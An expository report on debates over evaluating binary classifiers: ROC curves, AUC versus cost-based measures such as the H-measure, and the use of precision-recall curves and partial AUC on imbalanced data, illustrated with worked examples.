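Better teaching material helped researchers use both ROC curves and AUC. Fawcett wrote his tutorial to correct common misconceptions about ROC graphs, which he said looked simple but were easy to misuse. Hewlett-Packard's laboratories issued it in January 2003, Drummond and Holte recommended it in 2005, and a journal published a revised version in 2006. The tutorial explained how to draw, average and compare curves. It also gave a simple procedure for calculating AUC, which readers who wanted only the number could use on its own.

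Japkowicz gave social reasons for the slow change. New evaluation methods take time to learn, reviewers rarely demand methods they do not use themselves, and an author who adopts a stricter test may get less impressive results than competitors. She proposed that, as in drug development, independent evaluators test the algorithms that other researchers invent. Reporting AUC required a much smaller change, which may be why it met less resistance.

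In *Machine Learning as an Experimental Science (Revisited)*, Drummond wanted researchers to choose and justify an evaluation for each study. He noted that many participants at a 2004 workshop on ROC analysis were already using AUC, and warned against replacing "an old orthodoxy with a new one". He also considered AUC ineffective when the class imbalance was severe, although Japkowicz found it especially popular for imbalanced data. He was also concerned about qualities that no score captured, such as whether people could understand a classifier. He thought this had received less attention partly because nobody knew how to measure it.

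*Warning*, by Drummond and Japkowicz, described evaluation in machine learning as a habit bordering on ritual, in which authors followed fixed rules and readers trusted the results for that reason. The two did not agree on a remedy, so they wrote much of the paper as a debate. One side defended single numbers because other researchers could reproduce them and would draw the same conclusions. It also argued that AUC corrected many of accuracy's faults. The other side replied that reproducible numbers were useful only if they measured something people cared about, and that no one number could do this for researchers, reviewers and users alike.

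## Whether AUC is free of cost assumptions, 1999 to 2026

Researchers could calculate AUC without knowing any costs, but choosing a classifier by its AUC might still involve a hidden assumption about them, as choosing by accuracy does.

In a 1999 paper in *Pattern Recognition*, Niall Adams and David Hand argued that users rarely know exactly what each error costs but can often say something about the ratio between the costs. A bank's managers may be sure that a missed fraud is worse than a false alarm, and fairly sure that it is not a thousand times worse. Averaging over every possible ratio ignores this knowledge. In a passage that Drummond and Holte quote, Adams and Hand considered two classifiers whose ROC curves cross. They wrote that such an average "would be worthless" if the user knows which side of the crossing the true cost ratio is on.

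Their alternative was the LC index. The researcher lays out the possible cost ratios along a line and marks which classifier is cheaper at each. An expert then judges how likely each ratio is. For the bank's two fraud detectors, the rival is cheaper at ratios above 10. If the managers think every ratio from 5 to 25 is equally likely, the rival has a 75% chance of being cheaper.

The index does not show how much cheaper one classifier is than another. Adams and Hand considered plotting the difference in loss but rejected the idea because a cost ratio does not determine the actual costs. Costs of $20 and $10 have the same ratio as costs of $2 and $1, but produce ten times the loss. A classifier can therefore look better on the index because it is slightly cheaper at most ratios, even if it is far more expensive at the rest.

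### Turning an ROC point into a line

Drummond and Holte avoided this problem in their cost curves by dividing the expected cost by the highest possible cost, which is the cost of getting every case wrong. Multiplying both error costs by ten then makes no difference. In the full version of the plot, the horizontal axis combines costs with class proportions:

x = p(p) × c(FN) / [p(p) × c(FN) + p(n) × c(FP)]

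Each classifier is still a straight line from its false positive rate to its false negative rate, as in the simpler version for equal costs. The height, y, is now the classifier's cost as a share of the maximum.

In one of their examples, a classifier has a false positive rate of 35% and a true positive rate of 70%. Its single ROC point becomes a line from 0.35 at the left edge, where only false positives matter, to 0.30 at the right edge, where only missed positives matter.

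The two trivial rules are also lines, y = x for never flagging anything and y = 1 − x for flagging everything. The classifier's line is below both only when x is between 0.33 and 0.68. If 1% of transactions were fraudulent and a missed fraud cost 50 times as much as a false alarm, the bank would be at x = 0.34, just inside that range. On its 10,000 transactions, the classifier would cost $49,650, compared with $50,000 for never flagging.

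The ROC point is well above the diagonal, so a reader might not notice that the classifier is almost useless to this bank. The ROC plot does contain this information, but as a slope, which is hard to judge by eye. The line from the bottom left corner to the point has a slope of 2, and a slope of S corresponds to x = 1/(1 + S), so here x is one third.

Drummond and Holte thought that researchers could easily overlook such cases. They roughly repeated some of Pedro Domingos's experiments on a sonar data set. Domingos had changed the class proportions in the training data to account for cost ratios of up to ten to one. At ratios of five and ten to one, all the resulting decision trees cost more than giving every example the same label.

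Each threshold of a classifier has its own line, and the lowest line at each value of x forms the cost curve. The curve's corners correspond to the edges of the ROC convex hull. The area under the cost curve is the average cost if every value of x is equally likely, and a user who knows which values are likelier can give them more weight. Drummond and Holte remarked that AUC measures ranking rather than cost.

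### Hand's argument in four steps

Hand (2009), in *Measuring classifier performance*, argued that AUC does correspond to an average cost, but one with different weights for different classifiers. His argument has four steps:

1. Let c be the cost of a false positive divided by the combined cost of one false positive and one false negative. If a missed positive costs four times as much as a false alarm, c is 1/5. Setting the combined cost to 1, the average loss per case is c × p(n) × FPR + (1 − c) × p(p) × (1 − TPR).
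2. For each value of c, assume that the user chooses the threshold with the lowest loss. If the scores are accurate probabilities, that threshold is c itself, as in cost-sensitive learning.
3. If the user does not know c, average these minimum losses over its possible values, with a weight for each value.
4. Set the weights equal to the distribution of the classifier's own scores, so that a value of c counts for more if many cases have scores near it. The average loss is then 2 × p(p) × p(n) × (1 − AUC).

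On a given data set, AUC therefore ranks classifiers in the same order as the average loss in step 4. But classifiers usually have different score distributions, so their averages use different weights. Hand called this incoherent, because the seriousness of a missed fraud depends on the bank's situation, not on the program it uses to detect fraud. He compared it to measuring one person's height in inches and another's in centimetres, then deciding who is taller from the numbers alone.

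The weights can differ a great deal. Provost and Fawcett's two rankers both have an AUC of 0.70 on 50 positives and 50 negatives. Ranker A identifies 20 of the positives but cannot separate the other 80 cases. Since 30 of those are positive, an accurate score for each of the 80 is 37.5%. Ranker B identifies 20 of the negatives, and 50 of its remaining 80 cases are positive, so an accurate score for each is 62.5%. The next table shows the results of Hand's formula for both rankers.

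| | Ranker A | Ranker B |
|---|---|---|
| Value of c with 80% of the weight | 0.375 | 0.625 |
| Cost of a missed positive, in false alarms | 1.67 | 0.60 |
| Loss per 100 cases at that value | 18.75 | 18.75 |
| The other ranker's loss at the same value | 11.25 | 11.25 |

The other 20% of the weight falls on an extreme value of c at which the ranker has no loss, so both rankers have an average loss of 15 per 100 cases. This matches the formula, 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.15. Although their AUCs are equal, A's average mostly reflects a situation in which missed positives are the worse error, while B's mostly reflects one in which false alarms are worse. In each situation, the other ranker would have a 40% lower loss.

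Others had noticed parts of the problem before. Hand and Till had pointed out in 2001 that AUC implicitly weights thresholds by the distribution of scores. Hand and Anagnostopoulos (2021), in *Notes on the H‐measure of classifier performance*, acknowledged that Hilden had recognized in 1991 that AUC was unsuitable, although in 2009 they had not known of his work.

### The H-measure

Hand's solution was to use the same weights on c for every classifier. By default, he gave each value the weight

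6 × c × (1 − c)

This is a beta distribution, known as Beta(2,2). It is highest when the two errors cost the same and falls to zero at the extremes. Hand preferred it to equal weights because he thought that few users would consider extreme cost ratios as likely as moderate ones. The H-measure compares the resulting average loss with that of a classifier that cannot separate the classes at all:

H = 1 − (average loss of the classifier / average loss with no separation)

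The H-measure ranges from 0 for a useless classifier to 1 for a perfect one. *Cost-Sensitive Evaluation for Binary Classifiers* (2025) includes it among the few measures that rank classifiers in line with their total cost.

With the default weights, both rankers have an H of 0.26, because they are mirror images and the weights are symmetrical. A user who thinks missed positives are more serious could use another of Hand's suggestions, Beta(2,4), which peaks where a missed positive is three times as serious as a false alarm. Those weights separate the rankers, giving A an H of 0.16 and B an H of 0.34.

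Hand admitted that his default was arbitrary. He recommended that researchers with better information choose their own weights but also report the default result, so that others could make comparisons.

He also showed that AUC and the H-measure could disagree on real data. He built two logistic regression models to predict which bank customers would turn out badly, one from personal details such as age and number of children, and the other from their housing and loan costs. The second model had the higher AUC (0.591 against 0.567), but the first had the higher H (0.038 against 0.035). Both models were barely better than guessing and the difference in H is tiny, so the example is weak evidence that the choice of measure often matters.

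Hand and Anagnostopoulos later changed the default. They argued that when one class is very rare, users generally regard missing one of its members as the more serious error, so they moved the peak of the weights to the value of c that equals the share of positives. For the bank, with 1% fraud, the weights then peak where a missed fraud costs 99 times as much as a false alarm. This may be more realistic than assuming roughly equal costs, but H values calculated with the old default are not comparable with those calculated with the new one.

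### Thresholds chosen without regard to cost

Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri (2011), in *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*, rejected the assumption in step 2 that users always find the threshold that minimizes cost. Some users know nothing about ROC curves, and the best threshold on the validation data may not be the best on new cases.

They imagined a user who picks a case at random and uses its score as the threshold, whatever the costs are. They also made every value of c equally likely. Since the threshold has nothing to do with the costs, the two kinds of error are equally expensive on average, and each threshold's expected loss depends only on its error rate. Averaging over all the thresholds gives

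expected loss = 2 × p(p) × p(n) × (1 − AUC) + [p(p)² + p(n)²] / 2

They doubled Hand's cost scale to make the loss comparable with an error rate. For given class proportions, the second term is the same for every classifier, so a higher AUC always means a lower expected loss. The weights on costs and the rule for choosing a threshold are also the same for every classifier, so Hand's objection does not apply.

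If the two classes count equally, AUC is a rescaled average of the true positive rate and specificity over all thresholds. In the seven-case example from the start of the report, this average over the eight thresholds is 60.9%. Random guessing would give 50%, and a perfect ranking of the seven cases would give 71.9%. The classifier's average is halfway between these two values, as its AUC of 0.75 is halfway between 0.5 and 1.

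A perfect ranking scores only 71.9% because most of its thresholds are in the wrong place. This is a good reason to doubt that the imagined user is realistic, since someone with a perfect ranking and any idea of the costs would not normally choose a threshold at random. Hand's user makes perfect use of the cost information, which is also unlikely. Most real users probably fall between the two, so neither calculation gives the loss they should expect.

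Flach and colleagues also questioned the need for the H-measure. They showed that it was the area under Drummond and Holte's cost curve with two changes. Hand used costs alone on the horizontal axis instead of combining them with class proportions, and he used Beta(2,2) weights instead of equal ones. They thought neither choice was better justified than the one it replaced. The first change makes the H-measure depend on the class proportions, a dependence Hand considered necessary for any measure of loss.

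### AUC as a measure of ranking

Hand's criticism applies to AUC as a measure of the cost of classification errors. AUC is also the probability that a random positive scores above a random negative. That probability has the same meaning for every classifier, and Flach and colleagues stressed that nobody disputed this. Hand and Anagnostopoulos accepted AUC as a measure of how well a classifier separates the classes, but thought it had little relevance to most classification problems because cases do not usually arrive in pairs, one from each class.

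Ranking matters more directly when users can act on only a limited number of cases. If a charity has money for 20 letters, whether a donor gets one depends on how the other donors score, not on a fixed probability threshold. *A better Beta for the H measure of classification performance* (2012) limits the charge of incoherence to classification that depends only on a case's own score and the threshold, so the charge does not apply to the charity.

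Hand's 2009 paper contains a formula that suits such users. If every share of the population from 0% to 100% is equally likely to be the share selected, then

average true positive rate = p(p) / 2 + p(n) × AUC

For either of the two rankers, this is 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.70, or 60%. The formula involves no costs and uses the same weights for every classifier. But it assumes that a charity is as likely to write to 90% of people as to 1%. If the charity can never afford to contact more than a tenth of its past donors, most of the average comes from mailings it will never send.

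Hand recognised that a measure generally cannot keep both its weights on costs and its weights on specificity the same for every classifier. He chose to fix the weights on costs because he saw costs as part of the problem, whereas the user can choose the specificity. For the charity, the number of letters is the fixed part of the problem. The two sides seem to differ mainly in what they treat as fixed, which depends more on what limits the user's decisions than on the mathematics of AUC.

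*One Curve, Different Weights* (Baranovski, 2026) illustrates this with a lender who can afford three loans and has ten applicants, of whom five would repay and five would default. Model A has a higher AUC than model B (0.80 versus 0.72), but one of A's top three applicants would default, while all of B's would repay. A's advantage comes from its better ranking further down the list, where the lender makes no loans.

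The same example illustrates Hand's objection. A lender using model A to minimise cost would never stop at three loans, because the fourth applicant would also repay. With model B, stopping at three is the best choice for a lender whose two kinds of error cost the same. AUC weights the three-loan option equally for both models, even though the costs that would justify choosing it differ between them.

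If the lender's policy is known, Baranovski recommends comparing models by the true positive rate minus the false positive rate under that policy. For the top three applicants, the difference is 0.2 for A and 0.6 for B. The calculation requires no cost figures, but it implies a cost ratio. A rise of one percentage point in the true positive rate offsets the same rise in the false positive rate, so for the bank a missed fraud would count as much as 99 false alarms. Baranovski also gives a version for users who want to set the ratio themselves.

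### Choosing a measure to fit the decision

In *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) asked which measures researchers used and which decisions those measures suited. They used a language model to review 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences. Accuracy was the most common measure at ICML, a machine learning conference, and FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability, appearing in over half the papers that evaluated binary classifiers. AUC was more common at CHIL, a health conference.

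They recommended choosing a measure based on whether the classifier's users will decide each case separately or select a fixed number of cases, and whether the researcher knows the threshold, or the number to select, when comparing the models.

| | Each case decided separately | Fixed number of cases selected |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold or number uncertain | Brier score, log loss | AUC, area under the precision-recall curve |
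| Threshold or number known | Net benefit; accuracy if costs are equal | Precision or recall among the selected cases |

They thought most real applications involved separate decisions and uncertain thresholds, but found that few papers used the measures for such cases. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, coded as 1 for a positive and 0 for a negative. It is a proper scoring rule, meaning that forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probabilities they believe.

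The Brier score is also an average cost. Suppose a detector gives a transaction a 20% probability of fraud, and each user flags it if their own value of c is below 0.2. If the transaction is a fraud, users with higher values miss it and lose 1 − c. Averaging over all values of c from 0 to 1 gives a loss of (1 − 0.2)² / 2 = 0.32. If the transaction is honest, users with lower values raise a false alarm and lose c, for an average of 0.2² / 2 = 0.02. Each loss is half the squared error, so the Brier score, which is the mean squared error, is twice the average loss.

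The Brier score weights costs the same way for every classifier, so it avoids Hand's objection to AUC. It also penalises inaccurate probabilities, because it assumes that users take them at face value. But half its weight falls on cases where a false alarm is worse than a missed positive, which may be irrelevant to a hospital or a bank. *Decision-Aligned Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) calls the implicit weights of common proper scoring rules "pathological", since, for example, a missed disease is often much worse than an unnecessary treatment.

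Melissa Assel and colleagues had made a similar objection to the Brier score in 2017. They preferred decision curve analysis, a method that Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin had introduced in medicine in 2006. It measures the net benefit of acting on a classifier's predictions:

net benefit = TP / all cases − (FP / all cases) × c / (1 − c)

The last factor is the cost of a false alarm relative to a missed positive, which is $10/$500, or 0.02, for the bank. The original detector catches 80 frauds and raises 300 false alarms, so its net benefit per 10,000 transactions is 80 − 300 × 0.02 = 74, which makes it as useful as catching 74 frauds with no false alarms. The rival's net benefit is 90 − 400 × 0.02 = 82. The difference is eight frauds at $500 each, which equals the $4,000 that the bank would save by using the rival.

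A decision curve plots net benefit over a range of thresholds. Like a cost curve, it shows where one classifier becomes better than another, but it does not give a single number to report in a table. Flores and colleagues therefore proposed a version of the Brier score that averages the loss over only a plausible range of c. The researcher moves any probability outside the range to the nearest limit, calculates the Brier score, and subtracts the score that perfect predictions would get after the same adjustment. Dividing by the width of the range gives the average loss, again up to a constant factor.

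They tested this on models that predict breast cancer, which doctors can use to decide whether to offer the preventive drug tamoxifen. Recommended thresholds for treatment range from 1.66% to 3% risk of cancer. One of the four models used a 2% threshold during training.

| Model | AUC | Brier score (lower is better) | Loss from 1.66% to 3% (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression without breast density | 0.601 | 0.0263 | 0.000662 |
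| Logistic regression with breast density | 0.606 | 0.0263 | 0.000662 |
| Boosted trees | 0.574 | 0.0263 | 0.000662 |
| Boosted trees with a 2% threshold in training | 0.591 | 0.0415 | 0.000545 |

The last model is third by AUC and has by far the worst Brier score, but its loss is 18% lower than the others' in the range that doctors use. The lower loss is expected because the model's training focused on that range. A researcher choosing by AUC or Brier score, the usual measures, would still have rejected it. Flores and colleagues report that moderate changes to the limits did not alter the result. Their method requires scores that users can treat as probabilities.

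## Whether AUC suits rare classes, 2005 to 2026

Many researchers switched from accuracy to AUC because one of their classes was rare. When they said that AUC handles class imbalance, some meant that it stays the same when only the class proportions change, which is true if the cases within each class stay alike. Others meant that a high AUC shows a detector of rare events to be useful, but nearly all of such a detector's alarms can be false even when its AUC is very high.

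### One filter, two populations

Suppose a filter for harmful requests to a language model catches 90% of them and also flags 5% of harmless requests. If one request in 100 is harmful, 10,000 requests include 100 harmful ones, of which the filter catches 90, and 9,900 harmless ones, of which it flags 495. Its precision is 90/585, or about 15%. If only one request in 1,000 is harmful, it catches nine of the ten harmful requests and flags about 500 harmless ones, so its precision is about 1.8%. With r for the number of negatives per positive,

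precision = TPR / (TPR + r × FPR)

If the scores in both classes are normally distributed with equal spread, this filter has an AUC of 0.98 in both populations. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but makes the filter miss more harmful requests.

| False positive rate | True positive rate | Precision, 1 in 100 harmful | Precision, 1 in 1,000 harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90% | 15% | 1.8% |
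| 1% | 73% | 42% | 6.8% |
| 0.1% | 43% | 81% | 30% |

A precision of 1.8% means about 55 false alarms for every harmful request caught. That may be acceptable if a flag only sends the request to a slower, more careful check, but probably not if it blocks the user. The operator needs to know how rare harmful requests are and how serious a false alarm is, and AUC doesn't account for either.

### When the cases themselves change

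Webb and Ting (2005), in *On the Application of ROC Analysis to Predict Classification Performance*, questioned whether ROC curves stay the same when class proportions change. They saw no reason to expect stable curves if the attributes cause the class, or if a class contains subclasses whose frequencies change at different rates.

In *A Response to Webb and Ting's On the Application of ROC Analysis*, Fawcett and Flach (2005) describe a golfer who plays only when the weather is pleasant and there are no other commitments. Suppose a crude classifier looks only at the weather and predicts golf on every pleasant day. If the weather and the golfer's commitments are independent, its error rates are as follows.

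| | Days with golf | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasant on 50% of days, free on 50% | 25% | 100% | 33% |
| Pleasant on 80%, free on 50% | 40% | 100% | 67% |
| Pleasant on 50%, free on 80% | 40% | 100% | 17% |

The last two rows have the same share of golfing days, but the false positive rate has doubled in one and halved in the other. The original ROC point and the new share of golfing days are not enough to predict either result.

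Fawcett and Flach accepted Webb and Ting's criticism for problems in which the attributes cause the class, but replied that in many problems the class causes the attributes. For example, an epidemic makes an infection more common without changing its symptoms. Similarly, in a factory that makes fluorescent tubes, ageing heating elements produce more tubes with uneven coatings, but the defect looks the same. In such cases the ROC curve should stay the same. They thought Webb and Ting had overstated their criticism, though they also said it was impossible to state which kind of problem was more common in machine learning.

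They conceded the point about subclasses, using phone fraud as their example. Suppose the bank's original detector, which catches 80 of 100 frauds, catches 72 of the 80 ordinary frauds and 8 of the 20 frauds of a newer kind. If the newer kind grows to 80 cases and nothing else changes, the detector catches 104 of 160 frauds, and its true positive rate falls from 80% to 65%.

Fawcett and Flach also asked what researchers should use instead. Accuracy and precision don't avoid the problem, because both depend on the true and false positive rates and become unreliable when those rates change.

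AUC can also rise because of how researchers choose their negative cases. In the seven-case example from the start of the report, doubling every negative left the AUC at 0.75. Adding four new negatives with scores of 0.1 instead would create 12 more pairs, all in the right order, and raise the AUC to 21/24, or 0.875, although the classifier would be no better at the hard cases. Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024), in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, ran a similar test on a program that predicts which parts of an antibody bind to their target. Adding randomly chosen negatives did not affect its AUC, but adding copies of the lowest-scoring negative raised it. They thought this could explain why ecologists predicting where species live had found that AUC rose when they enlarged the map. The added land may have been mostly places where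 the species obviously could not live.

### The case for precision-recall curves

A precision-recall curve plots precision against recall, another name for the true positive rate, as the threshold changes. In *The Relationship Between Precision-Recall and ROC Curves*, Davis and Goadrich (2006) recommended these curves, already used in information retrieval, for data with a large class imbalance. They warned that ROC curves could give "an overly optimistic view" of an algorithm on such data. In their cancer detection example, the ROC curves of two algorithms looked similar and close to perfect, but the precision-recall curves showed that both had a lot of room for improvement and that one was clearly better. The ROC curves hid this because there were so many negatives that a large increase in false positives barely changed the false positive rate.

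Davis and Goadrich also proved that the two plots contain the same information. On a given data set, each point on one corresponds to a point on the other, except where recall is zero, and a classifier that dominates on one plot also dominates on the other. The two areas can therefore rank classifiers differently only when the curves cross. In an example with 20 positives and 2,000 negatives, one classifier had a lower AUC than the other, 0.813 against 0.875, but a much larger precision-recall area, 0.514 against 0.038, because it ranked over half of the positives very highly.

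The precision-recall area is also easier to miscalculate, because drawing straight lines between points can overstate it. Suppose one threshold gives five true positives and five false alarms, for a precision of 50%, and another gives ten true positives and 30 false alarms, for a precision of 25%. Between them, each extra true positive brings five false alarms, so a setting with seven true positives would have 15 false alarms and a precision of 32%. A straight line between the two points would give 40%. In an extreme case with a single observed point, Davis and Goadrich found that straight lines gave an area of 0.50 when the correct figure was 0.031.

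Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, tested the argument with simulated classifiers on 1,000 positives and either 1,000 or 10,000 negatives. At one threshold, a classifier found 500 positives in each dataset, with 160 false positives in the balanced data and 1,600 in the imbalanced data. Its ROC point was the same in both, but its precision fell from about three quarters to about one quarter.

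They then tested five programs that can be used to find the genes for microRNAs, small molecules that help regulate other genes. One data set had 819 real genes and 11,060 artificial sequences, made by shuffling real ones. The other, from a worm's genome, had 111 real genes among 13,555 candidates. The last row, for random guessing, follows from these numbers.

| Program | AUC, shuffled | AUC, worm | Precision-recall area, shuffled | Precision-recall area, worm |
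|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiRFinder | 0.992 | 0.772 | 0.945 | 0.106 |
| miPred | 0.991 | 0.707 | 0.976 | 0.024 |
| RNAmicro | 0.858 | 0.886 | 0.559 | 0.054 |
| ProMiR | 0.974 | 0.711 | 0.801 | 0.035 |
| RNAfold | 0.964 | 0.706 | 0.670 | 0.015 |
| Random guessing | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.008 |

RNAmicro had the highest AUC on the worm data, but a biologist with a limited budget would probably prefer MiRFinder. At one threshold, MiRFinder found about a quarter of the genes with a precision of about a quarter, or roughly 28 genes and 83 false alarms.

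The two data sets differ in difficulty as well as class proportions, because real stretches of genome are harder to tell from microRNA genes than shuffled sequences are. AUC reflected the added difficulty, falling sharply for four of the five programs, but it could not show that most of the genes the programs predicted would be false positives.

Saito and Rehmsmeier blamed an "intuitive but wrong interpretation of specificity", so their complaint was partly about readers. A specificity of 95% sounds high to someone who forgets how many negatives there are. Among 33 genome-wide studies with larger, imbalanced data sets, 22 used ROC curves or AUC, and only four used precision-recall curves or their area, which could have helped such readers.

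### The case against using them by default

Richardson and colleagues accepted that precision falls as positives become rarer, but denied that AUC obscured a fault in the classifier. They simulated three classifiers of different quality on 10,000 cases, with one, nine or 99 negatives per positive, and repeated this 1,000 times. Each classifier's typical AUC and the ranking of the three stayed the same across all three ratios, but their areas under the precision-recall curve changed drastically. In a related simulation, precision at the same point on the ROC curve was 87% with nine negatives per positive and 39% with 99.

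Precision therefore describes a classifier in a particular population, which is useful to people who work with that population but misleading to others. If a company tests its filter on data where one request in 10 is harmful, but only one in 100 is harmful in practice, the precision it reports will be far too high. Users who know the true and false positive rates can calculate the precision for their own population with the formula above, but nobody can convert a precision-recall area this way. Richardson and colleagues tried subtracting the score for random guessing, dividing by it and rescaling, but none of these removed the effect of the class proportions.

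McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, took on the common belief that the precision-recall area is the better way to compare models whenever positives are rare. They showed that both areas depend on the false positive rate at the score of each positive case:

AUC = 1 − average of FPR

precision-recall area = 1 − share of negatives × average of (FPR / share of cases flagged)

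A high threshold flags few cases, so dividing by the share of cases flagged gives more weight to false alarms near the top of the ranking. In the seven-case example, the AUC is 0.75 and the precision-recall area, calculated in the usual way as an average of precisions, is 0.76. Two of the positives each rank just below a negative. Swapping either one with the negative above it raises the AUC to 0.83. Swapping the higher pair raises the precision-recall area to 0.87, but swapping the lower pair raises it only to 0.81.

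The choice between the two areas therefore depends on which mistakes matter, whether or not one class is rare. McDermott and colleagues recommended the precision-recall area for tasks such as choosing a few molecules for expensive laboratory tests, and AUC for comparing models with no particular use in mind. They also recommended AUC for early cancer screening, where the worst error is to miss a patient whom the model has ranked low. But AUC gives no extra weight to mistakes low in the ranking, so it too is unsuited to screening, though less so than the precision-recall area.

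They also objected that precision-recall area can be unfair. If positives are more common in one group of people than in another, the first group will tend to fill the top of the ranking, where improvements raise the precision-recall area most. They simulated two groups in which 5% and 1% of cases were positive, and repeatedly chose whichever small change to the ranking raised the overall score most. Choosing by AUC improved the ranking in both groups, but choosing by precision-recall area favoured the group with more positives and, in the more realistic of two versions of the simulation, worsened the other group's ranking.

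The evidence from real data was weaker. In comparisons by sex and by race on four public data sets, the results were mixed where the groups had similar shares of positives. The bias grew with the difference in shares, with a rank correlation of 0.905, but there were only eight comparisons, and none had a difference as large as the simulated one.

McDermott and colleagues also searched more than 1.5 million papers and found 424 that repeated the belief. Of these, 167 cited no source, and another 135 cited only works in which it does not appear. The most common citation was to Davis and Goadrich, who had argued for the precision-recall curve but never claimed that the area under it was better than AUC. Authors who cited them treated the argument for the curve as support for the area under it, as many had done earlier with ROC curves.

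### Measuring only the low false positive rates

Someone who can tolerate few false alarms could use the partial AUC, which measures the area under the ROC curve over a limited range of false positive rates. Kumagai, Iwata and colleagues (2026), in *Partial AUC Maximization from Positive-unlabeled Data*, divide this area by the width of the range, which gives the average true positive rate within it. For a range from 0% to 10%, this average is also the probability that a random positive scores higher than a random negative from the 10% of negatives with the highest scores.

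Provost and Fawcett's two rankers both have a full AUC of 0.70, but their partial AUCs differ. Ranker A puts 40% of the positives at the top, while ranker B puts 40% of the negatives at the bottom. Over false positive rates from 0% to 10%, A's average true positive rate is 43% and B's is only 8%. Partial AUC, like full AUC, does not change when only the class proportions change.

Readers have to check which scale an author uses. The R package *pROC* offers a version, devised by Donna McClish, that is 0.5 for a useless classifier and 1 for a perfect one, whatever the range:

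standardised partial AUC = ½ × [1 + (area − area under the diagonal) / (largest possible area − area under the diagonal)]

On this scale A scores 0.70 and B scores 0.52.

The result also depends on the range of false positive rates. Carrington and colleagues recount that McClish compared CT examinations read with and without the patient's clinical history. The two differed significantly at a false positive rate of exactly 10%, but not over the range from 0% to 10%. *The clinical meaning of the area under a receiver operating characteristic curve* adds that comparisons of partial areas may lack the statistical power to detect real differences. Flores and colleagues object that partial areas still have no clear interpretation in terms of decisions.

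A 10% limit on the false positive rate may also be far too high. Richardson and colleagues suggest a partial AUC up to that limit for a researcher who can afford to test 100 antibodies out of 100,000. If nearly all the candidates are negatives, selecting 100 gives a false positive rate of at most about 0.1%. Roughly 99% of the range would then cover selections too large for the researcher to test.

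A simpler choice is to report the true positive rate at one low false positive rate. This follows the Neyman-Pearson method, which Bradley preferred for particular applications. *Quantitative maps of genetic interactions in yeast* reports the true positive rate at a false positive rate of 1% and the partial AUC up to 10%, because laboratories can often follow up only the first few candidates. *Validation of radiologists' findings by computer-aided detection (CAD) software*, a study of breast ultrasound, reports the partial AUC up to 20% and the sensitivity at a specificity of 90%.

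These figures are easy to understand but need many negative cases. With 200 healthy patients, the threshold for a 1% false positive rate depends on the two or three who happen to score highest.

### What researchers report now

AUC remains common in medical prediction. In the survey by Flores and colleagues, AUC was the favourite measure at the health conference, and the precision-recall area was also fairly common there.

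In other fields, some researchers report performance at low false positive rates alongside the AUC. *Exploring Self-Supervised Audio Models for Generalized Anomalous Sound Detection* (2025), on detecting abnormal machine sounds, gives both the AUC and the partial AUC for false positive rates up to 10%. Other researchers train classifiers to maximise the partial AUC directly. In *Closing the Approximation Gap of Partial AUC Optimization*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025) call the partial AUC pivotal where class imbalance and limits on decisions occur together, and propose more accurate ways to train on it.

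Kumagai and colleagues argue for the partial AUC in security, medicine and advertising. False alarms about harmless software disrupt people's work, and unnecessary biopsies hurt patients. In these fields, however, researchers often have no confirmed negatives from which to measure a false positive rate. A patient who has not had a biopsy may have an undetected cancer, and someone who did not click on an advertisement may still have been interested. Kumagai and colleagues therefore estimate the rate from known positives and unlabelled cases. With π for the share of positives in the population,

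FPR = (share of all cases flagged − π × share of positives flagged) / (1 − π)

In the filter example with one harmful request in 100, the filter flags 5.85% of all requests and 90% of the harmful ones. The formula gives (0.0585 − 0.01 × 0.90) / 0.99, which equals the correct 5%.

The method needs an accurate estimate of π, especially at very low false positive rates. At the strictest setting in the earlier table, the filter flags 43% of harmful requests and 0.1% of harmless ones. If its operator thought 1.2% of requests were harmful when the true share was 1%, the formula would give a false positive rate of about 0.013%, roughly an eighth of the true rate.

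Some researchers want to limit the share of alarms that are false, which a cap on the false positive rate does not do. *Local data augmentation for imbalanced binary classification* (2026) rejects both AUC and the area under the precision-recall curve because neither enforces such a limit. Its measure has the same form as AUC, but replaces the false positive rate with the share of alarms that are false. If at most 5% of its alarms could be false, the filter with an AUC of 0.98 would catch about 23% of harmful requests when one in 100 requests is harmful, and about 5% when one in 1,000 is.
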